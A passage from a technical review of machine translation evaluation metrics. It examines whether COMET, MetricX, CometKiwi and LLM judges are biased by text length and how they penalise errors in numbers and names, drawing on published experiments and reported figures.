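All four values are above the 0.540 of a perfect metric and below the value for a calibrated one. In the best weighted sum of *M* and *S* for predicting human scores, *S* has a negative weight if the metric is above the calibrated value, to correct for excessive dependence on the source, and a positive weight if it is below. Adding the source-only score would raise XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation with human scores from 0.650 to about 0.655, and MetricX-23's from 0.625 to about 0.643. So on these data the four metrics depend on the source slightly less than the best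 fit to human scores requires. This supports using them to predict human scores, but not to measure quality.

A correlation above 0.540 does not strictly prove that a metric guesses quality from the source, because human scores also contain errors. Suppose that XCOMET-Ensemble and the annotators both measured true quality with independent random errors, and that neither guessed from the source. The metric would then have to correlate with true quality at 0.95, and the annotators at only 0.68, to produce the observed 0.650 and 0.750. The metric is unlikely to have been so much more accurate than professional translators, especially since Dilanni and Deutsch found that extra rounds of human annotation ranked above every metric on English–German under their own measure. Part of XCOMET-Ensemble's score probably comes from the source, or from patterns it learned from the same data as the source-only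 metric.

The threshold for an excessive correlation depends on the data. For XCOMET-Ensemble, it would be 0.67 on English–German and 0.60 on Hebrew–English, where the source-only metric predicted human scores less well. It would be 0.57 on the 2024 English–German data, where the correlation with human scores was 0.262 for the source-only metric and 0.459 for XCOMET. A correlation of 0.750 would be excessive in all three cases.

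For COMET, the formula gives 0.540 / 0.396 = 1.36, which is impossible. A calibrated predictor with access to the source-only metric's information would agree with people at least as well as that metric does, but COMET agrees with them less well. Regression training therefore does not guarantee that a metric makes full use of the source.

### How much of this is length

The source-only metric takes the whole source as input, so another metric's scores could correlate with its scores without depending on length. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* compares the source-only metric with simple counts, using human scores from WMT24. The figures below are within-system correlations (Kendall's tau).

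| Predictor | MQM scores | Error span annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the source | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Syntactic complexity | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| Word rarity | −0.052 | −0.040 |
| Source-only metric | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| XCOMET, reference-free, with the translation | 0.278 | 0.221 |

Token count (words and punctuation marks) predicts MQM scores almost as well as the source-only network does. XCOMET, which also takes the translation as input, does only moderately better. For error span annotation, length accounts for a smaller share of what the network can predict. MQM sums penalties, which would produce such a difference, but the two columns also cover different language pairs. Rare words, often suspected of making a text hard to translate, did not help predict the scores at all.

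Two predictors can do equally well for different reasons, so it matters how closely their scores follow length. The same paper reports a Pearson correlation of −0.66 between source length and the scores of a retrained source-only metric. The researchers also had four systems translate each source and averaged XCOMET's scores for the translations. These averages had a correlation of −0.63 with source length, compared with −0.22 for the average human score for each source.

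Annotator noise is unlikely to explain this gap, since averaging over many translators and target languages cancels much of it. In the formula above, with length in place of *S*, a calibrated predictor could have a correlation of −0.63 only if the XCOMET averages correlated with the human averages at 0.35 or less. If they correlated more strongly, XCOMET depended on length more than the human scores justified. This is the best observational evidence of excess dependence on length, but it has two weaknesses. People did not rate the four systems' translations, some of which may really have been worse for long texts. A few very badly translated sources could also distort a Pearson correlation.

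Sentence length can also change while text length stays nearly constant. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English texts so that a sentinel metric would score them lower, and rewarded it for keeping the total length about the same. The model merged sentences into very long ones. The average sentinel score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, while average text length rose only from 120 to 127. CometKiwi's average score for Italian translations of the texts rose from 0.63 to 0.66. So a change can strongly affect a sentinel's scores without similarly affecting those of a metric that correlates with the sentinel on ordinary text. However, the sentinel named in the paper's list of models is the one trained on references, and the source-only version might respond differently.

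### Length in other collections

Human scores also fall with length outside WMT's MQM data. In *MTQE.en-he* (2026), a dataset of English sentences with Hebrew translations from Google Translate, the rank correlation between human score and segment length was −0.30, though many short segments also scored badly. English and Hebrew lengths correlated at 0.99, so a plot against translation length, like the one for XCOMET-Ensemble, is nearly a plot against source length.

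Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, looked for simple features that predict metric and human scores on English–German data. They found that sentence-level BLEU, COMET and especially the human scores correlated with source and translation length. The human scores were direct assessments, so their link to length did not come from adding up error penalties. That link was probably still weak, because a linear model that combined length with all their other features reached a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores.

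BLEU is not trained on human scores, so its link with length probably comes from how it is computed. For example, a short sentence contains few four-word sequences, so it has few chances to match a reference.

Zouhar and colleagues also trained a network to predict BLEU scores without the reference. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.553 when it was given only the source, 0.555 with only the translation, and 0.565 with both. A model can therefore predict a metric's scores from the source even when the metric, like BLEU, doesn't use the source, because the source, translation and reference share many properties.

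Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, show how length can hide a relationship between two automatic measures. They studied 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. They measured faithfulness with CometKiwi and fluency with a classifier that estimates, from the sequence of parts of speech, how closely a paragraph resembles prose originally written in English. Longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both, with rank correlations between length and score of −0.264 for CometKiwi and −0.157 for fluency.

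Two measures that both fall with length will seem to agree even if they have nothing else in common. Here that effect is worth (−0.264) × (−0.157) = 0.041. The observed correlation between fluency and CometKiwi was −0.037, close to zero. Removing the influence of length gives the *partial correlation*:

(−0.037 − 0.041) / √[(1 − 0.264²)(1 − 0.157²)] ≈ −0.08

The underlying relationship between metric scores and length is still weak, but about twice as strong as it first appeared. It was negative for human translations and Google Translate, and very slightly positive for TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google.

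Griebel and Underwood measured the similarity between source and translation by comparing vectors from another network, and found almost no correlation with length (0.007). They reasonably conclude that misaligned paragraphs do not explain CometKiwi's lower scores. But nobody rated these translations for quality, and such a coarse measure could easily miss a mistranslated clause, so the lower scores may reflect real errors. The fluency result depends on how they built the classifier. In three other versions, the correlation with length ranged from −0.25 to −0.43.

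### Comparing a metric with a simple count

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, developed a more systematic comparison for metrics that score dialogue and summaries. They asked whether a simple count agrees with human judgments as well as the metric does, and whether the metric agrees more with the count than with those judgments.

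For summaries, the measure was *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copying usually keeps a summary accurate, but a summary can copy a lot and still be wrong. DAE, a learned metric of accuracy, had a correlation of 0.38 with human scores and 0.76 with density. Density correlated with human scores about as strongly as DAE did. In dialogue, a combination of response length and perplexity (how unpredictable a language model finds the text) beat every learned metric on one of three datasets.

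A metric's higher correlation with the count than with human scores is, on its own, weak evidence of a fault. A calibrated predictor shows the same pattern whenever *r*(*H*, *S*) is greater than the square of *r*(*H*, *M*). This holds on Chinese–English, where 0.540 is greater than 0.650², or 0.42. DAE's figures would also roughly pass the calibration test, since 0.38 / 0.38 is 1 and its correlation with density was well below 1.

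Results on a narrower set of summarization systems strengthen the case against DAE. Across all pairs of systems, DAE picked the more accurate one 80% of the time and density 81%. Durmus and colleagues then kept only the systems that were accurate without copying much, which all had similarly low density. DAE's accuracy fell to 38% and density's to 40%, both worse than chance.

Their definition of a spurious correlate requires a second dataset of this kind. The feature must correlate with human scores in the ordinary data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A metric depends spuriously on the feature if, in that test set, its scores still correlate with the feature but no longer with human scores. For length in translation, such a test set would contain long translations that are as good as the short ones.

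### Causes that rise and fall together

In ordinary test sets, long segments contain more sentences, give systems more chances to make mistakes, and often come from particular domains, such as the WMT24 speech transcripts, which contain recognition errors. A metric's scores would fall with length in a similar way whether it detects real errors, recognises a hard domain, estimates difficulty from the wording or responds to length itself.

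Statistical control adjusts only for what has been measured. Short and long translations from the same domain can have the same human score and still differ in quality, because annotators miss errors and a long text has more errors to miss. If each sentence in translations marked as flawless has a 2% chance of containing a missed error, then 2% of the one-sentence translations and 18% of the ten-sentence translations contain at least one. A metric that caught these errors would rightly score the longer group lower, but a comparison of the two groups would count this as length bias. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing metrics on texts that vary in length but not in quality.

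## Experiments that vary length while quality stays fixed

Zhang and colleagues write their definition of length bias as a formula. For a source *x*, a translation *y* and a length *l*,

bias(*l*) = E[metric's score for *x* and *y*] − true quality

where the average covers all pairs of length *l*, and *l* can be the length of either text. Higher scores are better, so a negative bias means that the metric underrates translations of that length. A metric that scored every translation two points too low would also be biased by this formula, but harmlessly, since every comparison would come out the same. The bias does damage when it changes with length.

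In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the source and its translation together. A length bias found this way distorts comparisons between different texts but doesn't affect how a metric ranks translations of the same source. In the other experiment, they kept the source fixed and compared a longer translation with a shorter one. If the metric favors one because of its length, it can rank a worse translation above a better one.

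### Joining correct segments

The texts came from WMT24++, which extends the WMT24 test set to 55 languages and dialects. Professional translators could see the whole document as they worked, and post-editors then revised the translations, often rewriting them completely. Zhang and colleagues treat the revised versions as free of errors. They used translations from English into ten languages: German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese.

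Each document provided five passages, built from its first five segments of one or two sentences each. The shortest passage contains segment 1 with its translation, the next contains segments 1 and 2 with theirs, and so on up to all five. Because each passage extends the previous one, the topic stays the same and the text reads naturally. If every translation is flawless, the score should not change as the passage grows.

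The scores of all six reference-free metrics, which included learned metrics and LLM judges, fell as passages grew longer. Zhang and colleagues converted all scores to a 100-point scale. Between one segment and five, MetricX-24 lost 4.0 to 8.0 points depending on the language, CometKiwi lost 1.5 to 5.6, and one LLM judge lost up to 13.5. MetricX-24's score was lower for the longest passage than for the first segment alone in 80% of the 472 documents, ranging from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese.

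Input limits could have produced a similar result, because many metrics can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and so receive only part of a longer text. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) used reference-free metrics to choose among candidate translations. The metrics' performance held steady up to about 256 source tokens and then dropped quickly, because for most of them the 512-token limit covers source and translation together. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues excluded documents whose first five segments exceeded 500 tokens.

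Giving the metric a reference weakened the effect without removing it. Zhang and colleagues compared reference-free, reference-based and hybrid versions of MetricX-24, and scores fell less steeply for the two versions with access to references. They suggest that a reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Another possible explanation, based on the earlier argument about regression, is that a reference makes it easier to confirm that a new sentence is correct, so the metric relies less on the average score for texts of that kind.

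For German and Chinese, they repeated the test with an error in the first segment. They had the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro insert one major or minor error in accuracy or fluency without changing the length much, then appended correct segments as before. With a major error, MetricX-24's score changed less as the passage grew, but a minor error made little difference to the decline. AutoMQM, an LLM judge running on Gemini, showed no consistent pattern.

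Zhang and colleagues think that a major error gives the metric a strong enough signal to outweigh the effect of length. But two opposite effects could also be cancelling each other out. MQM deducts 5 points for a major error, however much correct text follows it. A network that partly averages over the text would raise its score as the share of correct text grew. If it also deducted a little for each new segment, its score could stay level even though it wasn't applying MQM's rule.

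### How large a drop to expect

A minor error lowers the score by 1 point on MQM's 25-point scale, or 4 points out of 100. A drop of 8 points over four added segments is 2 points per segment, or half a minor error, which makes the result less alarming. A metric trained by regression can reduce its loss by deducting the average penalty for any segment it can't check.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the drops they observed, especially for LLM judges, are far larger than the normal accumulation of small errors in a longer text would cause.

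Whether they do depends on how many errors we expect per segment. One estimate comes from *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which collected the penalties that WMT's annotators gave to human reference translations when rating them alongside machine translations. In 2024, the English–Spanish reference averaged 0.55 penalty points per segment, and the better of two English–German references averaged 1.96. If a metric deducted the average penalty for each added segment, its score should drop by that penalty multiplied by four segments, and by 4 again to convert to the 100-point scale.

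| Assumed quality of the added segments | MQM points per segment | Expected drop (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One minor error in every ten segments | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| Best English–Spanish system, 2024 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| English–Spanish reference, 2024 | 0.55 | 8.8 |
| Best English–German system, 2024 | 1.69 | 27.0 |
| Better English–German reference, 2024 | 1.96 | 31.4 |

MetricX-24's actual drops of 4.0 to 8.0 points are well above the figures in the top two rows and below those in the other three. The German figures are probably too high for this comparison because they include speech segments of about six sentences, many of which would have been too long for the joined passages. Even halved, they would be well above MetricX-24's largest drop.

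The reply by Zhang and colleagues therefore works only if we expect almost perfect text. The scores of a metric calibrated to ordinary professional quality, with no ability to check the translation, would have fallen further than MetricX-24's did. On these figures, the drop is no larger than we would expect from a reasonable predictor that detects errors imperfectly.

This defends MetricX-24 as a predictor of human scores but not as a measure of quality. If the passages are flawless, the metric rates five correct segments together up to 2 MQM points worse than the first one alone, the equivalent of two minor errors. That is a bias under the definition, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trace it to MetricX-24's training data, in which long texts without errors are scarce.

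CometKiwi's scores are not MQM penalties, so they can't be converted to minor errors. The conversion does apply to LLM judges that add up the errors they list. The defence based on squared error doesn't apply to these judges, because nobody trained them by regression on human scores. For such a judge, a drop of 13.5 points is equivalent to more than three minor errors in four supposedly perfect segments. Either the judge reported errors that weren't there or the segments contained errors.

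### Are the post-edits free of errors?

Zhang and colleagues assigned every passage a true penalty of zero because of how professionals had produced the translations. Kim and colleagues, who also built their tests on WMT24++ post-edits, describe these translations as high-quality but not error-free. Leftover errors hardly matter in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because they compare each text with a deliberately damaged copy that contains the same errors. But in Zhang and colleagues' joined-segment experiment, each added segment can introduce more errors.

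A few errors left after post-editing could explain MetricX-24's drop of 4 to 8 points, which corresponds to between a quarter and a half of a minor error per added segment. The two English–German references of 2024 averaged 1.96 and 2.23 penalty points per segment. If post-editors started from translations of that quality and removed three-quarters of the penalties, about half a point per segment would remain, enough to explain the largest drop. The English–Spanish reference was much better, so real errors could explain an 8-point drop there only if post-editing had removed almost none of them.

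Annotators also disagree about whether a long text has any errors at all. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation of the WMT23 data, whose segments are mostly long. When they scored one round against another, the F1 for identifying error-free segments was only 0.10. They suggest that in a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs, annotators often disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as a minor error. If annotators had scored the joined passages, they would probably have deducted points too, and more from the longer ones.

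Two other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that real errors don't explain all of the decline in scores. Scores from the versions of MetricX-24 that use a reference fell less, although these versions should be at least as good at finding errors. This is weak evidence, because the reference could contain the same errors as the post-edit. The second result is better evidence. When a MetricX model was retrained to predict errors per unit of length, its scores fell less on the longer passages but agreed with human scores about as well as before. If real errors had caused all of the original decline, the scores of an equally accurate metric should have fallen about as much.

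The direct check would be to have several annotators mark errors in the joined passages, and then to subtract the slope of their penalties from the metric's slope. This would replace the assumed slope of zero with a noisy measurement. It would also show whether the differences between languages come from the metrics or the translations.

### Paraphrases of the same source

Comparing two translations of the same source removes much of this difficulty, because both should convey the same content. Zhang and colleagues cut the WMT24++ texts into chunks of 200 to 500 tokens and had the language model Qwen3.5-9B write five paraphrases of each reference translation. They covered the same ten languages, this time with translation both from and into English.

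Zhang and colleagues scored the paraphrases with the reference-based version of MetricX and kept the best two if their scores differed by at least 0.1 and at most 1.0, the penalty for one minor error. A smaller difference suggested near-duplicates, and a larger one suggested a difference in quality. Two professional bilingual annotators then compared each pair with the source, without labels indicating which version was longer. The researchers kept the 1,759 of 1,851 pairs that both annotators independently judged equal.

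Seeing the two versions together probably made the annotators more likely to notice a difference. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators who marked Chinese–English translations side by side reported more major accuracy errors than those who used ordinary MQM, possibly because an error stands out when only one of the translations contains it. For English–German, the two methods gave similar proportions of each kind of error. Small differences in quality may remain among the 1,759 pairs, but they would look like a length bias only if the shorter versions were consistently better or consistently worse than the longer ones.

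The table shows how often each metric gave the shorter version the higher score, with ties counted as half.

| Metric | Pairs scored | Shorter version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 1,759 | 55.3% |
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 1,759 | 54.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | 1,759 | 53.2% |
| AutoMQM on Llama-3.1-8B | 731 | 50.8% |
| AutoMQM on Qwen3-8B | 940 | 49.5% |
| AutoMQM on Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1,759 | 41.5% |

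An unbiased metric should score 50%. If the 1,759 pairs were independent, its score would fall between about 47.7% and 52.3% in 19 cases out of 20. The pairs are not fully independent, since the ten languages share the same English texts, so the real range is somewhat wider. xCOMET's result is close to the edge of that range.

Among the learned metrics, MetricX-24 clearly favors shorter versions only out of English, and CometKiwi only into English. MetricX-24 scored the shorter version higher in 56.4% of pairs out of English but only 51.9% into English, which could easily be chance. CometKiwi did so in 50.4% of pairs out of English and 60.4% into English, where its results ranged from 50.0% for Arabic to 75.7% for Japanese.

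Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured the longer version, giving the shorter one the higher score in only 40.6% of pairs for translation out of English and 42.2% for translation into English. Earlier researchers found a similar verbosity bias in LLM judges on other tasks, where the judges tend to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality. The smaller Llama and Qwen models showed no length bias, but they often failed to return a usable list of errors, mainly for long texts. These failures were about equally common for the longer and shorter versions, so they probably did not bias the comparison, although they left the longest texts underrepresented.

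An earlier version of the paper ran this test only on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi and concluded that reference-free metrics systematically favour shorter translations. The revised version adds the other four metrics and limits the conclusion to learned metrics. This narrower conclusion is more accurate, though the average bias is modest even among learned metrics.

If length causes the bias, a larger difference in length should produce a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues report results for each language and length difference. Adding up their counts over the ten languages, apart from a few groups of fewer than five pairs, gives the following percentages for the shorter version:

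| Extra tokens in the longer version | Out of English: pairs | MetricX-24 | CometKiwi | Into English: pairs | MetricX-24 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20 | 482 | 54% | 50% | 569 | 51% | 53% |
| 20–40 | 191 | 59% | 47% | 220 | 54% | 69% |
| 40–60 | 106 | 62% | 58% | 87 | 47% | 71% |
| over 60 | 54 | 59% | 44% | 28 | 64% | 86% |

CometKiwi's scores into English follow the expected pattern closely. MetricX-24's scores out of English rise and then level off, and the other two columns show no clear trend. About 60% of pairs differ by no more than 20 tokens, in texts of at least 200 tokens, so the overall averages mostly describe small differences in length. They may understate how strongly a metric responds when one translation is much longer than its competitor.

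Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content, and a metric might reasonably react to a translation whose length is unusual for its language. Zhang and colleagues tested this by correlating each language's typical expansion with the size of the bias. One of the 24 correlations had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

The experiment has two other limits. It records which version scored higher but not by how much, so a bias of 60% could come from differences too small to matter in practice. The filter may also have weakened the result for MetricX-24. It discarded pairs to which the metric's reference-based version gave very different scores. Because that version also has some length bias, the discarded pairs may include some of those in which length most influenced the reference-free version.

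The joined-segment drop and the paraphrase bias need not have the same cause. For translations out of English, CometKiwi's scores fell in the joined-segment experiment but did not favor long or short translations in the paraphrase experiment. A shared cause could still explain the results for CometKiwi into English and MetricX-24 out of English. A network that learned to give lower scores to long sources could estimate source length partly from the translation, and would then also give the wordier of two translations a lower score.

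### LLM judges that mark fewer errors in longer texts

Domhan and Zhu (2025) found in *Same evaluation, more tokens* that LLM judges mark too few errors in long texts, which seems to contradict the joined-segment results. They used WMT24 translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, which professional annotators had already scored with MQM. Each judge received the same translations, with the same errors, in three forms: single segments, whole documents, and random groups of five documents. Source and translation together averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens respectively.

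Domhan and Zhu tested six language models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. With a prompt based on GEMBA-MQM, the models marked fewer errors in total when they received a whole document than when they received its segments one at a time, and fewer still when they received five documents at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens for an English–German document, while its answers for the separate segments totaled about 1,000.

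One possible reason is that the models have rarely had to produce answers that long. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of the replies were shorter than 516 tokens. Showing the judge five worked examples about as long as the test text increased the number of errors only slightly, and asking for an overall quality score as well did not solve the problem.

Giving the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time worked better. Domhan and Zhu report the running time and the number of errors marked per second for two of the models. Multiplying the time by the rate and dividing by the number of documents gives the errors per document shown below. Ranking accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs ranked in the right order.

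| Model and method | Errors marked per document: one document at a time | Five at once | Ranking accuracy: one at a time | Five at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole text | 4.7 | 1.7 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence by sentence | 8.9 | 8.6 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole text | 5.5 | 2.7 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, sentence by sentence | 11.0 | 10.6 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

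When five documents were joined and evaluated as one text, Qwen2.5-32B marked almost two-thirds fewer errors and DeepSeek-V3 marked half as many. Evaluating the text sentence by sentence nearly removed this effect and improved both models' rankings.

A method that marks more errors isn't necessarily better, since some of them may be false alarms. When Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on about 43,000 human-annotated examples of all three lengths, it marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than it did with other methods. However, its counts became more even across lengths and its ranking accuracy stayed high. The sentence-by-sentence method marked passages that overlapped more with the annotators', so at least some of the additional errors were real. Its main weakness is that it can't penalise a missing sentence, because the judge only assesses sentences that are in the translation.

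Other researchers used the method in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) to evaluate literary translations, because earlier LLM judges often missed errors in long inputs. They also divided the total penalty by the length of the document.

### Why the two results are compatible

Zhang and colleagues found a higher penalty for five segments together than for the first one alone. Domhan and Zhu found fewer errors marked in a whole document than in its parts combined. The same judge could produce both results. Suppose that a judge marks one error in each of five segments when it receives them separately, but only three errors in total when it receives all five together, all minor. Zhang and colleagues would see the penalty rise from 1 to 3, while Domhan and Zhu would see the number of errors fall from 5 to 3.

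The judge in this example tends to mark errors in any text, so more text leads to more marks, though the tendency weakens in longer inputs. It does not use length as a sign of poor quality, so an LLM judge can have a length bias under the formal definition without relying on length as a shortcut.

Other results confirm that LLM judges find errors where people do not. Almaghout and colleagues compared four LLM judges with human annotators on 14 language pairs from WMT25. The F1 for identifying error-free segments was 0.47 between two human annotators, 0.37 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and a human, and only 0.05 between DeepSeek-V3.1 and a human. On minor errors, all four judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. A judge like DeepSeek-V3.1 is likely to deduct points from almost every long, high-quality translation.

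Whether length raises or lowers scores also depends on the quality of the translations. The post-edits that Zhang and colleagues used contained few or no errors, so most of the errors the judges marked were probably false alarms, which accumulate with length and make long texts look worse than they are. The translations that Domhan and Zhu used contained many errors, and a judge that misses more of them in longer texts scores those texts too high. Good and bad long translations may then receive scores that are too close together. This could explain why DeepSeek-V3's ranking accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.6% when it received five documents at once, although Qwen2.5-32B's did not fall.

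Domhan and Zhu's comparison would also be a useful test for learned metrics. Suppose that MetricX-24 deducts an average of 0.4 MQM points from each correct segment when it scores the segments separately. Five segments would then lose 2 points, so the same small error repeated five times would explain a drop of 1.6 points from the first segment to the joined passage. If the joined passage lost more than 2 points, the extra penalty would have to come from joining the segments, and length would be the most likely cause.

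## What has been tested about named entities

Perrella and colleagues suggest two shortcuts, source length and the number of named entities. For named entities, they offer a thought experiment but no measurements. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a real metric gives translations lower scores for containing many names.

Most research on names in translation does not test whether metrics use names as a shortcut. For example, the Italian question "Qual è la trama de *Il Giovane Holden*?" asks for the plot of *The Catcher in the Rye*, but a word-for-word translation would call the book "The Young Holden". If translation systems often made such mistakes, that would show that names are hard to translate. If a metric gave the wrong title a high score, that would show that the metric can miss such errors. To show that the metric uses names as a shortcut, it would have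 to score the correct translation lower than an equally good translation of a question without a title.

### How hard names are to translate

In *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024) use this example to introduce a test set of about 58,000 translated questions. They chose entities whose names differ greatly between languages. Annotators wrote English questions about these entities, each under 25 words and easy to translate apart from the name, and translators put the questions into ten languages. A system gets a name right if its translation contains one of the accepted forms. GPT-4 got 25.3% of the names right, and NLLB-200, an open translation model, got 17.9%.

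The result shows that some names are very hard to translate, but not that a text with five names is harder than a text with one. The researchers selected these names for their difficulty and did not vary how many a question contained. Many names are easy, such as "Angela Merkel", which a system can copy from English into German unchanged.

SemEval-2025 Task 2, a competition on translating texts with names, measured name accuracy in the same way. In an English–Korean analysis, *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) found that a name's popularity affected how well systems translated the name but had no significant effect on how well they translated the rest of the sentence.

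Human error annotations are a better guide to how much errors in names lower quality scores in ordinary text. Of ten sets of MQM annotations that WMT released from 2022 to 2024, only three distinguish name errors from other mistranslations. Kim and colleagues counted the errors in those three sets. The last column below shows the result of applying the standard MQM penalties to their counts.

| Test set | Name errors, share of errors in machine translations | Share of errors in human references | Penalty points per reference segment from name errors |
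|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian 2022 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.03 |
| Hebrew–English 2023 | 16.5% | 14.7% | 0.17 |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 0.12 |

Name errors are a small part of the total in two of the three sets of machine translations, but they can be serious. All 15 name errors in the English–Spanish reference were major and accounted for about a fifth of its penalty points.

These results are still only counts of errors. No study seems to have related the number of names in a source to MQM or DA scores, although the data are public. Such a study would have to compare sources of similar length. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* found that rare words hardly predicted human scores, which is indirect evidence against such a relationship because many names are rare words.

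### Letting COMET choose the translation

The evidence that metrics overlook wrong names is much better. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for COMET's blind spots by letting it choose between translations:

1. A translation model generates 100 random translations of a source.
2. COMET scores each candidate repeatedly, using the candidates in turn as the reference.
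3. The candidate with the highest average score wins.

If COMET is not very sensitive to numbers, a candidate translation with a wrong number can score highest even when most of the others have the right one. One top-scoring candidate gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. Another misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

Amrhein and Sennrich ran the procedure on about 1,000 news texts in each direction between German and English, using two versions of COMET and two older metrics. They checked automatically whether the numbers in each winning translation matched the source and whether the names of people matched a human reference. The figures are F1 scores. Beam search, the usual way to produce a translation, looks for the output with the highest probability under the translation model and uses no metric.

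| How the translation was chosen | Numbers: German–English | English–German | Names: German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET trained on DA | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET retrained on artificial errors | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

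The automatic check is rough, since it counts "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm". Even a second human translation scored only 73.7 and 77.7 for names. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. They found that about 4.5% of numbers were wrong in the translations chosen with BLEU and chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

The result for names is less uniform. The DA version did clearly worse than the older metrics on English–German, but about as well as BLEU on German–English. The procedure also departs from COMET's usual use by giving it flawed candidates as references. When COMET instead chose the candidate closest to two human translations, the MQM version's score for German–English numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4, so poor references explain much of its low score.

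### Altering digits, names and nouns

A translation with a wrong number might score highest because it is better in other respects. To isolate the effect of a single error, Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one number, name or ordinary noun, and measured how far its average COMET score fell, again using the 100 candidates as references. The table gives the German–English results for the DA version and three retrained versions.

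| Version of COMET | Character added: number | Name | Noun | Whole item replaced: number | Name | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.047 | −0.054 | −0.255 | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.2 | −0.059 | −0.067 | −0.230 | −0.082 | −0.127 | −0.287 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.5 | −0.243 | −0.229 | −0.337 | −0.312 | −0.197 | −0.320 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.8 | −0.435 | −0.412 | −0.401 | −0.547 | −0.267 | −0.320 |

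The original COMET deducted about five times as much for an extra letter in a noun as for an extra letter in a name or an extra digit in a number. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an extra letter usually turns a noun into an obvious non-word, while an extra digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole item is a fairer test, and COMET then deducted 2.6 times as much for a noun as for a name. With two human translations as references, all the deductions grew, but those for nouns were still far larger.

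COMET's scores did fall after the changes, and in an earlier WMT test it had mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with the wrong number. But the deduction for a wrong name was too small to matter much among translations that differ in other ways. Two human translations of the same source differed in score by 0.111 on average, so harmless rewording changed the score almost as much as replacing a name (0.122).

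### Retraining on artificial errors

Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that COMET had seen too few errors in numbers and names in training. They took the German–English and English–German translations in its training data that contained a number or name, and made a copy of each with an error in it. They gave each copy the original's human score minus a fixed penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. This added about 61,000 artificial examples to 640,000 real ones.

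The smallest penalty changed little. With the largest penalty, COMET deducted slightly more for an extra letter in a name than in a noun. The deduction for replacing a whole name more than doubled, even though the training examples had not included replaced names, but it was still smaller than the deduction for replacing a whole noun. Larger shares of artificial data brought no further improvement.

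When choosing between candidates, the version with the largest penalty made considerably fewer errors than the original but did not eliminate them, as the last row of the earlier table shows. It did not beat the older metrics for English–German. For German–English, it beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names, although Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that it could not beat the older metrics.

### What newer metrics do

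ACES, a collection of 36,476 test cases in 146 language pairs, makes the test harder. Each case pairs a good translation with a bad one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of difficulty for names and numbers. At the easiest level, the bad translation is the good one with a name or number changed. At the other two, the bad translation is the reference with a name or number changed, and the good translation is worded either much like the reference or very differently. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference will tend to prefer the bad translation at these two levels. The main results combine these cases with other mistranslations, from idioms to pronouns, so they don't show how metrics did on names.

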